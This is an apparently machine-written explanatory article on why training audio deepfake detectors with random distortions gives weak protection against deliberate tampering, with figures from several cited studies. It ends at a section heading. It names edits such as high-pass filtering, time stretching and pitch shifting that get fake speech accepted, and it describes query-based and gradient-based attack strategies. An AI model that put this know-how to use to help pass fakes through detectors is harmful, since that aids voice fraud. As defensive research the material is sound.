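# Why training on common audio distortions often fails to protect classifiers against deliberate manipulation

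## Audio classifiers, augmentation and deliberate manipulation

An audio classifier is a program that sorts recordings into categories, such as which word someone spoke, who spoke it, or whether a person spoke it at all. Developers often train classifiers on copies of their recordings with noise, echo, compression or other common distortions added. This practice, called augmentation, only partly achieves one of its aims, which is to help classifiers withstand deliberate tampering as well as everyday distortion. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CLAD*, trained a detector of faked speech on recordings altered in many ways, including fading. The detector accepted 3.02% of the fakes without a fade and 11.47% after the researchers applied one particular shape of fade.

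A manipulation is a deliberate change to a recording, meant to make a classifier err while a listener still accepts the recording. The change may be an ordinary one, such as the echo of a tiled bathroom, which a fraudster can add after finding that echoes help fool the classifier.

### From recording to decision

Most of the evidence comes from deepfake speech detection. The detector has to distinguish between recordings of real people (genuine speech, or "bona fide" in the technical literature) and fake speech. The fakes come from text-to-speech systems or from voice converters, which make one person's speech sound like another's.

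A digital recording is a list of numbers, called samples, that each give the height of the sound wave at one instant. At the usual rate of 16 kHz, there are 16,000 samples per second. Detectors typically take in about four seconds of audio, cutting longer recordings and repeating shorter ones. Some compute hand-designed features, such as the energy in each frequency band over short windows, and feed those into a neural network. Others feed the network the samples directly (the raw waveform). Either way, the network reduces the recording to a representation, a vector of perhaps a few hundred features, and a final layer turns that vector into a score. A higher score usually means "more likely genuine". Whoever runs the detector picks a threshold and accepts every recording that scores at or above it.

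Three detectors recur in the literature. *End-to-end anti-spoofing with RawNet2* (Tak, Patino and colleagues, 2020) adapted RawNet2 from speaker recognition. The model passes the raw waveform through a bank of fixed band-pass filters and a stack of convolutional layers, and a recurrent layer then condenses the output into one vector. *AASIST* (Jung, Heo and colleagues, 2021) introduced a detector of the same name, which analyses the audio for traces of synthesis across frequency and across time in parallel and learns how to weigh the two together. With 297,000 parameters, it is tiny by current standards. *Automatic speaker verification spoofing and deepfake detection using wav2vec 2.0* (Tak, Todisco and colleagues, 2022) replaced AASIST's first filters with wav2vec 2.0, a network of about 300 million parameters pretrained on unlabelled speech in 128 languages, none of it synthetic. The two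 parts, wav2vec 2.0 as the self-supervised front end and AASIST as the back end, were trained jointly on labelled genuine and fake speech.

All three learned to detect fakes from the "logical access" part of the ASVspoof 2019 benchmark, in which the fakes reach the detector as files and not through a loudspeaker. In *ASVspoof 2019*, Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues (2019) built it from studio-quality English recordings of 107 speakers. The training set has 2,580 genuine recordings and 22,800 fakes from six synthesis methods. The evaluation set has 7,355 genuine recordings and 63,882 fakes from thirteen methods, eleven of which do not occur in training. The benchmark therefore tests whether a detector copes with unfamiliar synthesis, but it barely tests whether the detector copes with editing, because nobody sent these recordings down a telephone line or put them through an audio editor.

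Detectors do very well on this benchmark. The usual measure is the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where a detector accepts fakes and rejects genuine speech at the same rate. AASIST reached an EER of 0.83% in its best run and 1.13% on average. *ASVspoof 5* (2024) describes the successor benchmark, which adds compression and attacks computed to fool detectors. Detectors are doing well on that benchmark too, and the one in *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) has an EER of 0.14%.

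### Augmentation as developers practise it

The distortions used in training are ones that recordings pick up in ordinary life. Developers list them, give each a range of settings, and choose among them at random. The list in *FakeMark* (2025), for example, includes playback speed between 0.9 and 1.1 times the original, an echo delayed by 0.1 to 0.5 seconds, white and pink noise, a low-pass filter at 5 kHz, and compression with a neural codec. The training program picks one distortion, each with equal probability, and applies it to the current batch of recordings. One of the schemes in *Fake Speech Wild* (2025) is simpler and either leaves the recording unchanged or adds other voices, noise, music or the acoustics of a room.

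RawBoost is a common recipe in deepfake detection. Tak, Kamble and colleagues (2021), in *RawBoost*, designed it to imitate telephony without needing any library of noise recordings. It has three ingredients:

- Filtering that cuts notches at random frequencies and adds harmonics, much as codecs and transmission channels do.
- Sudden disturbances at up to 10% of the samples, each scaled to the sample it hits, which imitate clipping and faulty microphones.
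- Steady background noise with a randomly shaped spectrum.

The last of these produces the altered recording y[n] = x[n] + g·z[n], where x[n] is the n-th sample of the original recording, z[n] is the filtered noise, and g sets the loudness of the noise. RawBoost chooses g by drawing a signal-to-noise ratio uniformly between 10 and 40 dB. It also draws its other ranged settings uniformly, and it makes new draws during training instead of storing a fixed set of altered copies.

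RawBoost works against the distortions it imitates. RawNet2, trained on ASVspoof 2019 and tested on the telephone recordings of ASVspoof 2021, had an EER of 9.50% without RawBoost and 5.31% with the best combination of ingredients. Tak and colleagues found that RawBoost lowered the wav2vec 2.0 detector's EER from 4.48% to 0.82% in the best of three runs, and from 6.15% to 1.00% on average. But when they tried the telephone settings on a second ASVspoof 2021 set, in which the recordings had gone through audio compression, the average EER fell only from 7.70% to 7.32%, whereas the steady-noise ingredient alone lowered it to 3.69%. *Teffic-Audio* (2026) similarly finds clear gains from RawBoost mainly on the two ASVspoof 2021 sets, and little gain or even harm on some others.

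A 2026 competition gave a clearer picture of how far this protection extends. In *RADAR Challenge 2026*, Luong, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied random sequences of trimming, reverberation, music, fading, compression and other edits to more than 100,000 genuine and fake recordings. Their baseline, the wav2vec 2.0 detector trained with RawBoost, had an EER of 42.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The best team achieved 5.10%. Editing doesn't explain all of the baseline's errors, because the recordings also covered several languages and recent speech synthesisers that were new to the baseline. Even so, training with RawBoost on ASVspoof 2019 remains a standard starting point, used for example in *Conflict-Aware Meta-Learning for Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026).

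Augmented copies keep their original labels because MP3 compression or echo doesn't change whether a recording came from a person or a synthesiser. But the processed audio may no longer show which it was. Luong and colleagues note that severe processing can leave genuine speech with artefacts that overlap with those of fakes, and that they kept the labels anyway for simplicity.

"Naive" augmentation means drawing distortions at random from a fixed list and training with the ordinary classification loss. For a recording x with label y, the training program draws a distortion t and adjusts the network to reduce −log p(y | t(x)), where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. Over many passes through the data, this lowers the average loss over all draws. The procedure never searches for the distortion that the detector handles worst, and the loss does not compare the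 representations of two altered copies of the same recording. Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025), in *DeePen*, use "naive" similarly, to describe retraining a detector on every available modification indiscriminately.

### Three levels of opponent

Most opponents want a detector to accept a fake, but some want it to reject an authentic recording. How much the opponent can learn about the detector matters most for the defence.

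The blind editor is at the lowest level, applying ordinary processing without knowing whether it will fool the classifier. This needs no knowledge of machine learning and hardly any computing. Wu and colleagues tested seven such manipulations: added noise, volume changes, fading, time stretching, resampling, shifting in time, and echo. DeePen has seventeen, including background music, pitch shifts and inserted silence, and draws their settings at random, which closely resembles augmentation. A blind editor can still succeed if a common edit happens to exploit a weakness in the classifier, and people who never tested anything can then hear about that edit and use it.

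A querying opponent can submit recordings to the detector and see its answers, and so can try many edits, keep the ones that help, and build on them. In *Proteus*, Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed (2026) describe a testing tool of the same name that they built at the company Resemble AI. It runs this kind of search against the company's own detector, with 35 types of edit in about 110 settings, and uses the detector's numerical score to determine whether an edit brought the recording closer to fooling it. *MixedTruth* (2026) considers an opponent who sees only the final verdict and so cannot tell an edit that nearly works from one that does nothing.

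The strongest opponent has the detector's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how the score would change if each individual sample moved slightly up or down. This opponent adds a small signal δ to the fake v instead of choosing an echo, and uses the gradients to compute δ so that the score of v + δ crosses the threshold. Such a δ is called an optimised perturbation. An opponent without the parameters can compute δ against a different detector and hope that it also works on the target. *Escaping the Linearity Trap* (2026) studies this approach for faked singing.

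*Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) assumes an attacker with access to the detector's gradients, following the cryptographic principle that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. It adds that a defence that works against this attacker also works against weaker ones. That follows only if the weaker attackers make the same kind of change to the audio. A slow fade over half the recording, for example, changes the waveform far more than any small δ, yet listeners find it unremarkable. Knowing more about the detector and having a wider choice of changes are separate advantages, and a defence against one may not protect against the other.

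All three opponents must preserve the words, keep the voice sounding like the person it imitates, and produce a recording that a listener could plausibly come across. The gradient-holding opponent keeps δ small, which largely preserves the words and the voice, so the main risk is audible hiss or buzz. The blind editor relies on familiar edits. The querying opponent needs explicit checks, because a search that rewards only a changed score will readily ruin the recording. Proteus transcribes each recording before and after editing and discards the edit if the word error rate between the transcripts reaches 15% or a speaker similarity score falls to 0.80 or below. In one run, these checks rejected 12,558 of 17,405 candidates (72%).

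Published tests vary in how strictly they apply the constraint. Wu and colleagues left out pitch shifting because it may change who seems to be speaking, while DeePen shifts pitch by up to five semitones. DeePen's low-pass filter can also remove everything above 300 Hz, about where the telephone band begins. That may fool a detector, but it would leave little usable speech for a fraudulent phone call.

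### False acceptances, equal error rate and the threshold

The false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of fakes that a detector accepts as genuine at a given threshold, which is also the success rate of someone trying to get fakes through. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the FAR equals the share of genuine recordings that the detector rejects. If no threshold makes the two rates exactly equal on a finite test set, evaluators average them at the threshold where they are closest.

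Suppose a detector scores ten genuine recordings at 3, 5, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 and 9, and ten fakes at 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 6. With the threshold at 5, it rejects one genuine recording and accepts one fake. Both error rates are 10%, so the equal error rate (EER) is 10%, and the operator leaves the threshold at 5.

Suppose an opponent finds an edit that raises the score of every fake by 3. Five of the ten fakes now reach the threshold, so the FAR rises to 50%. An evaluator who recomputes the EER on the new scores can move the threshold to 7, where the detector accepts two fakes and rejects two genuine recordings, for an EER of 20%. The 50% figure measures the damage, because the operator set the threshold before the attack. The EER measures how well the scores still separate the two classes, which is also the error rate the operator could reach by learning of the attack and resetting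 the threshold.

The two measures can also part ways in the other direction. Suppose some processing step lowers every score by 3, genuine and fake alike:

| Case | FAR at threshold 5 | Genuine rejected at threshold 5 | Recomputed EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Fakes score 3 higher | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| All recordings score 3 lower | 0% | 50% | 10% |

In the last row, the detector rejects half of all genuine speakers, even though the FAR looks perfect and the EER has not changed. The EER does not change because the scores still rank the recordings in the same order. Zhou and Wang (2026) prove in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure* that no strictly increasing change to the scores can alter the EER.

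They also found something close to that last row in a real system. The wav2vec 2.0 detector had an EER of 0.21% on ASVspoof 2019. They kept the threshold from that test and ran the detector on In-the-Wild, a separate collection of 31,779 recordings. It accepted only 0.3% of the fakes but rejected 78.7% of the genuine speech, while the EER recomputed on In-the-Wild was 11.2%. These errors came from unfamiliar recordings, with no opponent involved. *AUDDT* (2025) also argues that EER is too optimistic for a service that has to fix one threshold in advance, and reports accuracy at a single threshold instead.

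Wu and colleagues set the threshold at the EER point on unaltered data and then altered only the fakes. This is the right way to measure an opponent's success, but it makes some manipulations appear to help the detector. Playing fakes back at 0.9 times their speed cut AASIST's FAR from 0.83% to 0.03%, probably because the stretching algorithm leaves traces like those of speech synthesis. Stretching a genuine recording would presumably leave the same traces. Müller and colleagues altered genuine speech too, in DeePen, and time stretching was among the edits most likely to make the openly available detectors classify it as fake. A low FAR after a manipulation is therefore a good result only if the detector still accepts genuine recordings processed in the same way.

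## Average loss in training, worst-case loss under attack

A developer who augments the training data wants a classifier that does well on most distortions, whereas an opponent needs only one distortion that the classifier gets wrong. Let f be the classifier, L its loss, and P the distribution from which training draws each distortion t. For a recording x with label y, augmentation minimises the expected loss,

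E[L(f(t(x)), y)],

averaged over the training recordings. The opponent has a set T of changes that a listener would accept, and looks for the one with the worst-case loss,

max L(f(t(x)), y), over all t in T.

The average loss can be close to zero while the worst-case loss is large. Suppose a detector gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 at 98% of the distortion settings in P, and 0.01 at the other 2%. With the usual loss, −log p, the average is about 0.10 and the maximum is 4.6. If the bad settings make up only 0.1% of the draws, the maximum is still 4.6, but the average falls to 0.015, barely above the 0.010 of a detector with no bad settings.

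Training may also miss the bad settings altogether. If the network sees a clip 100 times, each time with freshly drawn settings, there is about a 90% chance (0.999^100) that none of the bad 0.1% comes up. Augmentation can still fix the weakness, but only if other clips share it and expose it during training.

Robey, Chamon and colleagues measured the gap in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network on images with random changes of up to 8/255 of the brightness range at each pixel. It classified 91.15% of test images correctly under random changes of that size, but only 1.08% when a gradient-based search chose the changes within the same limits. A network trained without the random changes scored 91.31% and 1.25%, so training on them made almost no difference to either figure.

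A compromise method concentrates training on the worst small share of the random changes to each image. This raised the proportion of images that the network classified correctly under at least 99% of random changes from 79.19% to 88.55%, but accuracy against the search was 0.71%. A network can therefore classify nearly nine in ten images correctly under almost all allowed changes and still fail on the worst change almost every time. Standard adversarial training, which trains on changes chosen to raise the loss, reached 47.07% against the search but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about ten percentage points.

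In some cases no classifier can minimise both average and worst-case error. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) studies two classes of data with Gaussian distributions. When the classes are equally common, the same classifier minimises both ordinary error and error under worst-case perturbations. When one class is more common, no classifier does, however much data or computing the developer has. A recent method deliberately favours average performance. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) generates damaging perturbations, then gives the most damaging ones less weight in training to help the classifier survive random perturbations more often. A developer who expects an opponent to search for damaging perturbations would want the opposite weighting.

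### Repeated tries

Suppose an edit with randomly chosen settings has a 2% chance of making a detector accept a particular fake. An attacker who can check each result and try up to 50 independent settings succeeds with probability 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. With 150 tries, the probability is about 95%.

In published tests, a figure like the 2% is usually an average over many clips, so the effect of 50 tries depends on how the failures are spread among the clips. If every clip fools the detector at 2% of the settings, 50 tries get 64% of the fakes through. If 2% of the clips fool it at every setting and the rest never do, 50 tries still get only 2% through. Real detectors fall somewhere between, so 64% is the most that 50 independent random tries can achieve on average.

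Tries can also be correlated because their settings are similar. Fifty echoes with almost the same delay are little more than one test. A sensible attacker spreads the tries out, which can work better than choosing settings independently at random. For example, if the bad 2% is one continuous band of fade lengths, 50 evenly spaced lengths are certain to hit it. A search guided by the detector's scores, like Proteus's, can do even better.

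### Random augmentation against worst-of-ten training

The cleanest comparison of the two objectives comes from work on images. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) let an attacker rotate images by up to 30 degrees and shift them by up to about 10% of their width and height. They trained one set of networks on rotations and shifts drawn at random from the same range, so any remaining weakness is not due to a manipulation missing from training.

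"Worst-of-10" training draws ten random transformations of each image, runs the network on all ten, and trains on the one with the highest loss. In one experiment on images, this took about six times as long as standard training. The method needs only the loss for each candidate, not gradients through the transformation, so it would also suit audio edits such as MP3 compression.

Every network was tested on unaltered images, on one random transformation of each image, and on a grid of 775 combinations of rotation angle and shift. In the grid test, an image counted as correct only if the network classified all 775 versions correctly. The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in 10 classes), and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes).

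| Dataset | Training | Unaltered | One random change | Worst on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST | Random augmentation | 99.5% | 99.4% | 95.8% |
| MNIST | Worst-of-10 | 99.5% | 99.4% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random augmentation | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst-of-10 | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |
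| ImageNet | Standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet | Random augmentation | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| ImageNet | Worst-of-10 | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

On the digits, random augmentation was nearly enough. On CIFAR-10 it helped a great deal, but accuracy was still 32 points lower under the worst change than under a random one. On ImageNet it raised accuracy by five points under random changes but only 1.5 points on the grid, and it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by ten points. Worst-of-10 training added about 20 points on the grid without reducing accuracy on unaltered images. The protection random augmentation gives against a search therefore depends heavily on the task, even when training covers the whole range of the attack.

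Widening the range of the random augmentation helped much less than training on the worst draw. When Engstrom and colleagues extended it to rotations of up to 40 degrees and slightly larger shifts, accuracy on the CIFAR-10 grid rose from 58.9% to 61.7%. With enough padding to keep the whole picture in view, the augmented CIFAR-10 network still scored 90.8% on random changes and 63.6% on the grid, so the gap doesn't arise because rotated images lose their corners.

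These results also show how strongly the outcomes of different random changes to the same image can be correlated. The augmented CIFAR-10 network classified 90.9% of images correctly after one random change. If its failures were independent, it would classify 0.909^10, or 39%, of images correctly under every one of ten random changes. The actual figure was 79.9%, because the failures were concentrated in certain images. But ten tries caused only about a third of the accuracy loss found with the full grid, so a developer who tests a few random settings per recording can badly underestimate the damage from an attacker who tries many.

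Gradients gave the attacker little help. A 200-step gradient search over angle and shift lowered the same network's accuracy only to 85.9%, while ten random guesses lowered it further. The loss has many small peaks as the angle and shift vary, and a search that only climbs gets stuck on them. When an edit has only a few parameters, an attacker who knows nothing about the network's internals may therefore do as well as one who has all its weights.

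Engstrom and colleagues raised accuracy on the grid further, to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet, by combining worst-of-10 training with a vote over several randomly transformed copies of each test image. Later work added a loss term that pushes the network to respond to the worst-case transformed image as it does to the original. According to *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019), this improves ordinary accuracy as well as resistance to rotations and shifts.

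### Random noise and aligned noise

For small signals added to a recording, we can predict the size of the gap with simple geometry. A linear classifier computes the score w·x + b, where x is the list of d samples and w holds one weight per sample. Adding a signal r changes the score by w·r. Among all signals with the same length ‖r‖ (the square root of the sum of the squared samples), the one with the same shape as w changes the score most, by ‖w‖‖r‖.

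If r is instead random noise with no preferred direction, the contributions of its samples mostly cancel, and on average only 1/d of its energy lies along w. Amplitude is proportional to the square root of energy, so the typical change in the score is ‖w‖‖r‖/√d.

For a four-second clip of 64,600 samples, √d is about 254, so random noise must have 254 times the amplitude of the aligned signal (48 dB louder) to move the score as far. White noise 10 dB below the level of the speech is plainly audible but typically moves the score no further than an aligned signal 58 dB below the speech. Training on such noise therefore gives the classifier very little information about the one direction that an attacker with access to its gradients would use.

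Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proved a version of this for classifiers' decisions in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*. They compared the length of the smallest perturbation that flips a decision with the greatest length at which random noise flips it with a probability of at most ε, averaging each over the data. For a linear classifier and any ε below 1/12, the average noise length is at least √d/√(2 ln(2/ε)) times the average perturbation length, and at most √d/√(1 − 12ε) times. With ε at 1%, the ratio is between about 0.31√d and 1.07√d, or between 78 and 271 for the four-second clip.

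One numerical illustration used artificial images of a single line, either vertical or horizontal. The images with vertical lines were also very slightly brighter. A linear classifier separated the two classes perfectly by adding up the brightness, without using the direction of the line. The smallest perturbation that fooled the classifier had a length of 0.1 whatever the size of the image, but the classifier tolerated more random noise as the number of pixels grew. At 2,500 pixels, it tolerated random noise at least 15 times as large as the smallest successful perturbation.

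Deep networks are not linear, but Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the √d factor still holds, up to constants, if the boundary between two classes is nearly flat around the example. They also found that if an attacker can combine only m randomly chosen directions out of d, the smallest successful perturbation is about √(d/m) times as large as it would be with all the directions available. They checked this prediction on four image classifiers, with m as low as 1% of d, and the average measured sizes were between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted ones.

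An attacker limited to 1% of the directions in a four-second clip (646 of them) would need a perturbation about ten times (20 dB) larger than an unrestricted attacker's, while pure noise would have to be 48 dB larger. A perturbation can therefore be mostly random and still be dangerous. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) extends the analysis to other kinds of random noise.

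All these measurements come from image classifiers, so the figure of 48 dB is an extrapolation for an audio detector. The argument also does not cover echoes, fades and other edits that change the waveform a great deal but have only a few parameters. For those, the gap between the average and the worst case has to be measured in experiments like the one on rotations. Defending against such edits is also largely a separate problem from defending against optimised perturbations. Engstrom and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 network trained against optimised pixel perturbations scored only 6.0% on the grid of rotations and shifts.

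### Why errors in noise still matter

It would be easy to conclude that training on noise is irrelevant to security. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that it is not, because errors in random noise and errors under optimised perturbations come from the same boundary. For a linear classifier, the error rate in noise determines exactly how far away the nearest error is:

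distance = −σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise at each pixel or sample, μ is the error rate in that noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For an error rate of 1%, −Φ⁻¹(μ) is 2.33. In their example, σ is 0.1 and the image has 3,072 values, so the noise has a typical length of 5.54. An error rate of 1% in that noise implies an error at a distance of 0.23, more than 20 times closer.

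This reverses the √d argument. Ford and colleagues found that real networks roughly followed the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The perturbations that fool these networks are about as small as one would expect from their error rates in noise, so their small size needs no further explanation.

The formula also shows why progress through noise training is slow. For the four-second clip, if the classifier makes errors on 1% of white noise samples, the smallest change that causes an error is about 109 times smaller than the noise, or 41 dB below it. Cutting the error rate to one in a million only raises that change to 35 dB below the noise. An attacker therefore needs a signal only about twice as large as before, even though training has removed 9,999 of every 10,000 errors in noise.

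Even good average performance on noisy images is hard to achieve. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noisy images until it classified 99.9% of them correctly, but its accuracy was only 77.5% on new images with the same noise. The noise training moderately improved resistance to optimised perturbations, though adversarial training improved it more. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) reports a much larger benefit on an artificial visual task with practically unlimited training data, where training with Gaussian noise was roughly equivalent to a 90% reduction in adversarial errors.

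Robey and colleagues probably saw no benefit because their training noise was too small. It had a standard deviation of about 0.02 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, while Ford and colleagues trained with noise of up to 0.4. By the linear formula, a 1% error rate in the smaller noise guarantees only that the nearest error is at least 0.04 away, and the search that Robey and colleagues used could reach a distance of 1.7. The training noise has to be far larger than the attack to move the boundary out of an attacker's reach.

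*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods across 229 image classifiers. Adversarial training usually improved robustness to random perturbations as well, in most cases more than methods designed for that purpose. Training on random perturbations kept accuracy on unaltered images higher, but it did not match adversarial training's robustness to optimised perturbations.

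The link doesn't extend to every distortion, either. Ford and colleagues found that noise training and adversarial training both made networks less accurate on images with fog or altered contrast. On the most severe contrast change, the adversarially trained network was 55% accurate, compared with 85% for the ordinary one. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) recommends combining adversarial training with varied augmentation, because adversarially trained networks still perform poorly when the test data differ greatly from the training data.

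The two views agree that a nearly flat boundary can lie very close to an example and still cause few errors in random noise. Both also imply that the gap disappears only when those errors do. In the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues, the two tolerances become equal when ε is zero, and Ford and colleagues stress that a classifier that still makes mistakes in random noise cannot be secure against an opponent who chooses the noise. Errors in noise therefore prove that a detector is vulnerable, but a low error rate is not evidence that it is safe.

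## How far training on one distortion protects against another

In the experiments on rotated images, the attacker used only changes within the range covered in training. An audio attacker can also choose a kind of edit that training left out. Augmentation then helps only if training on one manipulation family (one kind of change, with all its settings) also protects against another.

The most detailed evidence on audio comes from the DeePen experiments of Müller and colleagues. They took 200 genuine and 200 fake clips from ASVspoof 2019, and the same numbers from MLAAD, a newer collection that covers more than 55 speech synthesisers and over 25 languages. They made 17 edited versions of every clip, one for each family of edits, which gave 7,200 files per dataset including the unedited clips. They used half for training and half for testing, so each family had about 100 genuine and 100 fake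 test clips in each dataset.

### Seventeen edits against existing detectors

Müller and colleagues first ran the files through six openly available detectors and several commercial services. All of them had weaknesses, but the edits that caused errors on genuine speech were different from those that caused errors on fake speech.

On ASVspoof 2019, the wav2vec 2.0 detector accepted every unedited genuine clip but only 3% of the time-stretched ones. The two strongest commercial services accepted 14% and 25% of the stretched clips. High-pass filtering, which removes low frequencies, was better at getting fakes accepted. RawNet2 recognised 93% of unedited fakes but only 18% of filtered ones, and one commercial service's recognition rate on the MLAAD fakes fell from 94% to 13%. Even adding a short silence at the start of the clip lowered the wav2vec 2.0 detector's recognition of fakes from 99%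 to 74%.

### Retraining on one family or on all seventeen

The researchers then trained the wav2vec 2.0 detector themselves, on ASVspoof 2019 and MLAAD and without RawBoost. They trained one version without edited clips, a separate version with each family alone, and one with all 17 families. They repeated each training run five times and averaged the results. The table shows accuracy on ASVspoof 2019 clips for eight of the families. Guessing would score about 50%.

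| Edit in the test | Trained without edits | Trained on the same family | Trained on the best other family | Trained on all 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-pass filter | 50.8% | 87.1% | 59.6% | 85.7% |
| Time stretch | 51.5% | 85.2% | 80.6% | 84.5% |
| Pitch shift | 55.0% | 78.1% | 79.1% | 80.2% |
| Echo | 59.9% | 92.5% | 65.9% | 93.6% |
| Autotune | 66.7% | 93.6% | 70.1% | 95.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 74.7% | 96.3% | 93.0% | 96.1% |
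| Amplitude modulation | 82.2% | 96.9% | 88.0% | 97.3% |
| Background music | 84.1% | 91.9% | 91.6% | 93.3% |

Autotune moves the pitch to the nearest note of a musical scale, and amplitude modulation makes the volume rise and fall a few times per second.

Training on all 17 families raised mean accuracy from 82.0% to 94.9% and lowered accuracy on unedited clips by only 0.3 points. But accuracy was still only about 80% for pitch shifting, 85% for time stretching and 86% for high-pass filtering. The test also favoured the defender, because the training and test settings came from the same ranges. Müller and colleagues describe splitting the files after editing them, so versions of the same clip may have ended up in both the training and test sets.

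Training on a single family of distortions usually helped mainly against that family. Averaged over the ASVspoof 2019 table, it raised accuracy by about 13 points against that family and by 1.5 points against each of the others. On MLAAD, the gains were 14 and 0.3 points. Some families left little room for improvement, but the same pattern holds for the damaging ones. Training on echoes raised accuracy against echoes by 32.6 points, while training on any other single family raised it by at most 6.0.

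The clearest exception is time stretching and pitch shifting, where training on either edit protects against the other almost as well as against itself. Müller and colleagues made both edits with the audio library librosa, which shifts pitch by stretching the recording and then resampling it to its original length. Both edits would therefore leave traces of the stretching step. This is a likelier reason than the one the researchers suggest, which is that stretching also changes the pitch and the detector responds mostly to pitch. Librosa stretches time without changing the pitch.

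Training on one kind of noise can also protect against another. Training on Gaussian noise, a steady hiss, raised accuracy against recorded background noise by 7.8 points, nearly as much as training on background noise itself (8.2 points). But training on one distortion doesn't always help much against a similar one. Reverberation and echo both add delayed copies of the sound, yet training on reverberation raised accuracy against echoes by only 2.5 points. The reverberation was probably too mild for training on it to change the detector much, since the detector was already 99.2% accurate on reverberant clips without retraining.

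Training on one family of distortions can also make a detector less accurate against another. On MLAAD, the detector was 80.5% accurate against autotune without retraining. Retraining it on a single other family lowered that figure in 14 of 16 cases, and by more than 10 points in five of those. Gaussian noise lowered it most, to 66.2%. Retraining on all 17 families, including autotune, raised it to 99.4%.

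Training with RawBoost, which adds filtering and noise but doesn't change timing or pitch, appeared to protect a detector against filtering and noise but not against pitch shifting or time stretching. The public wav2vec 2.0 detector, which its developers trained with RawBoost, accepted 86% of high-pass filtered genuine clips from ASVspoof 2019, compared with 2% for the version that Müller and colleagues trained without edits. With Gaussian noise, the figures were 99% and 51%. Both detectors accepted few genuine clips after pitch shifting (10% and 11%) or time stretching (3% for both). The comparison is imperfect because the version without RawBoost also had MLAAD in its training data.

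### Which threats augmentation removes

Accuracy combines errors on genuine speech with errors on fakes. Müller and colleagues also report their ASVspoof 2019 results separately for each class, and augmentation affected the two classes very differently. The next table compares the detector trained without edits to the one trained on all 17 families.

| Edit in the test | Genuine accepted, before | Genuine accepted, after | Fakes accepted, before | Fakes accepted, after |
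|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-pass filter | 2.0% | 97.2% | 0.4% | 25.8% |
| Time stretch | 3.0% | 94.8% | 0.0% | 25.8% |
| Pitch shift | 11.0% | 95.2% | 1.0% | 34.8% |
| Echo | 20.0% | 96.8% | 0.2% | 9.6% |
| Autotune | 33.4% | 91.8% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 51.4% | 97.6% | 2.0% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 17 | 63.7% | 98.1% | 1.7% | 8.8% |

With augmentation, the detector accepted at least 91% of genuine clips in every family, which nearly removed the threat to authentic recordings. Without it, anyone could discredit a real recording by stretching it slightly, or overwhelm reviewers with false alarms. Augmentation also helps honest people whose recordings happen to contain an echo or background noise.

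The retrained detector did worse on fakes in 16 of the 17 families. Before retraining, it had caught the stretched and pitch-shifted fakes only because it called almost everything with those edits fake. Once it had learned to accept stretched genuine speech, it also accepted a quarter of the stretched fakes. Some of this loss may come from the choice of threshold, since Müller and colleagues report accuracy at only one. An operator could set a stricter threshold to catch more fakes, but would lose some of the gain on genuine speech.

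Even so, the false acceptance rate stayed below 10% in 12 of the 17 families, and accuracy reached at least 93% in 14 of them. Augmentation therefore removes most of the danger from a blind editor who applies one common edit at settings the developer anticipated, but the danger remains substantial if that editor happens to choose a pitch shift, a time stretch or a high-pass filter.

### Nine families in place of seventeen

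A developer may not need to train on every family. To choose a smaller set, Müller and colleagues found the training family that raised accuracy the most for each edit in the test, and kept that family if the gain was at least five points. This left nine families: background noise, background music, amplitude modulation, autotune, echo, Gaussian noise, high-pass filtering, MP3 compression and time stretching. Pitch shifting dropped out because training on time stretching protected against it slightly better than training on pitch shifting did.

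Training on these nine families raised mean accuracy by 12.6 points, almost as much as training on all 17. On MLAAD, the gains were 13.4 points with the nine and 14.6 with all 17. Müller and colleagues conclude that the smaller set generalises to unseen attacks, because the test included eight families left out of training. But the rule left those eight out because they added little difficulty. The detector was already about 90% accurate or better on seven of them, and time stretching covered the eighth. Although the result is good evidence that developers can save training time, it is weak evidence of how well a detector would handle edits that nobody has listed.

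Low-pass filtering, which narrowly missed selection with a best gain of 4.8 points, shows the risk of leaving a family out of training. The detector trained on the nine selected families did no better against it than the one trained without edits (89.8%), while the detector trained on all 17 reached 93.2%. On MLAAD, the gap between nine families and all 17 was wider, at 86.6% and 95.0%.

### Similarity between training and test distortions

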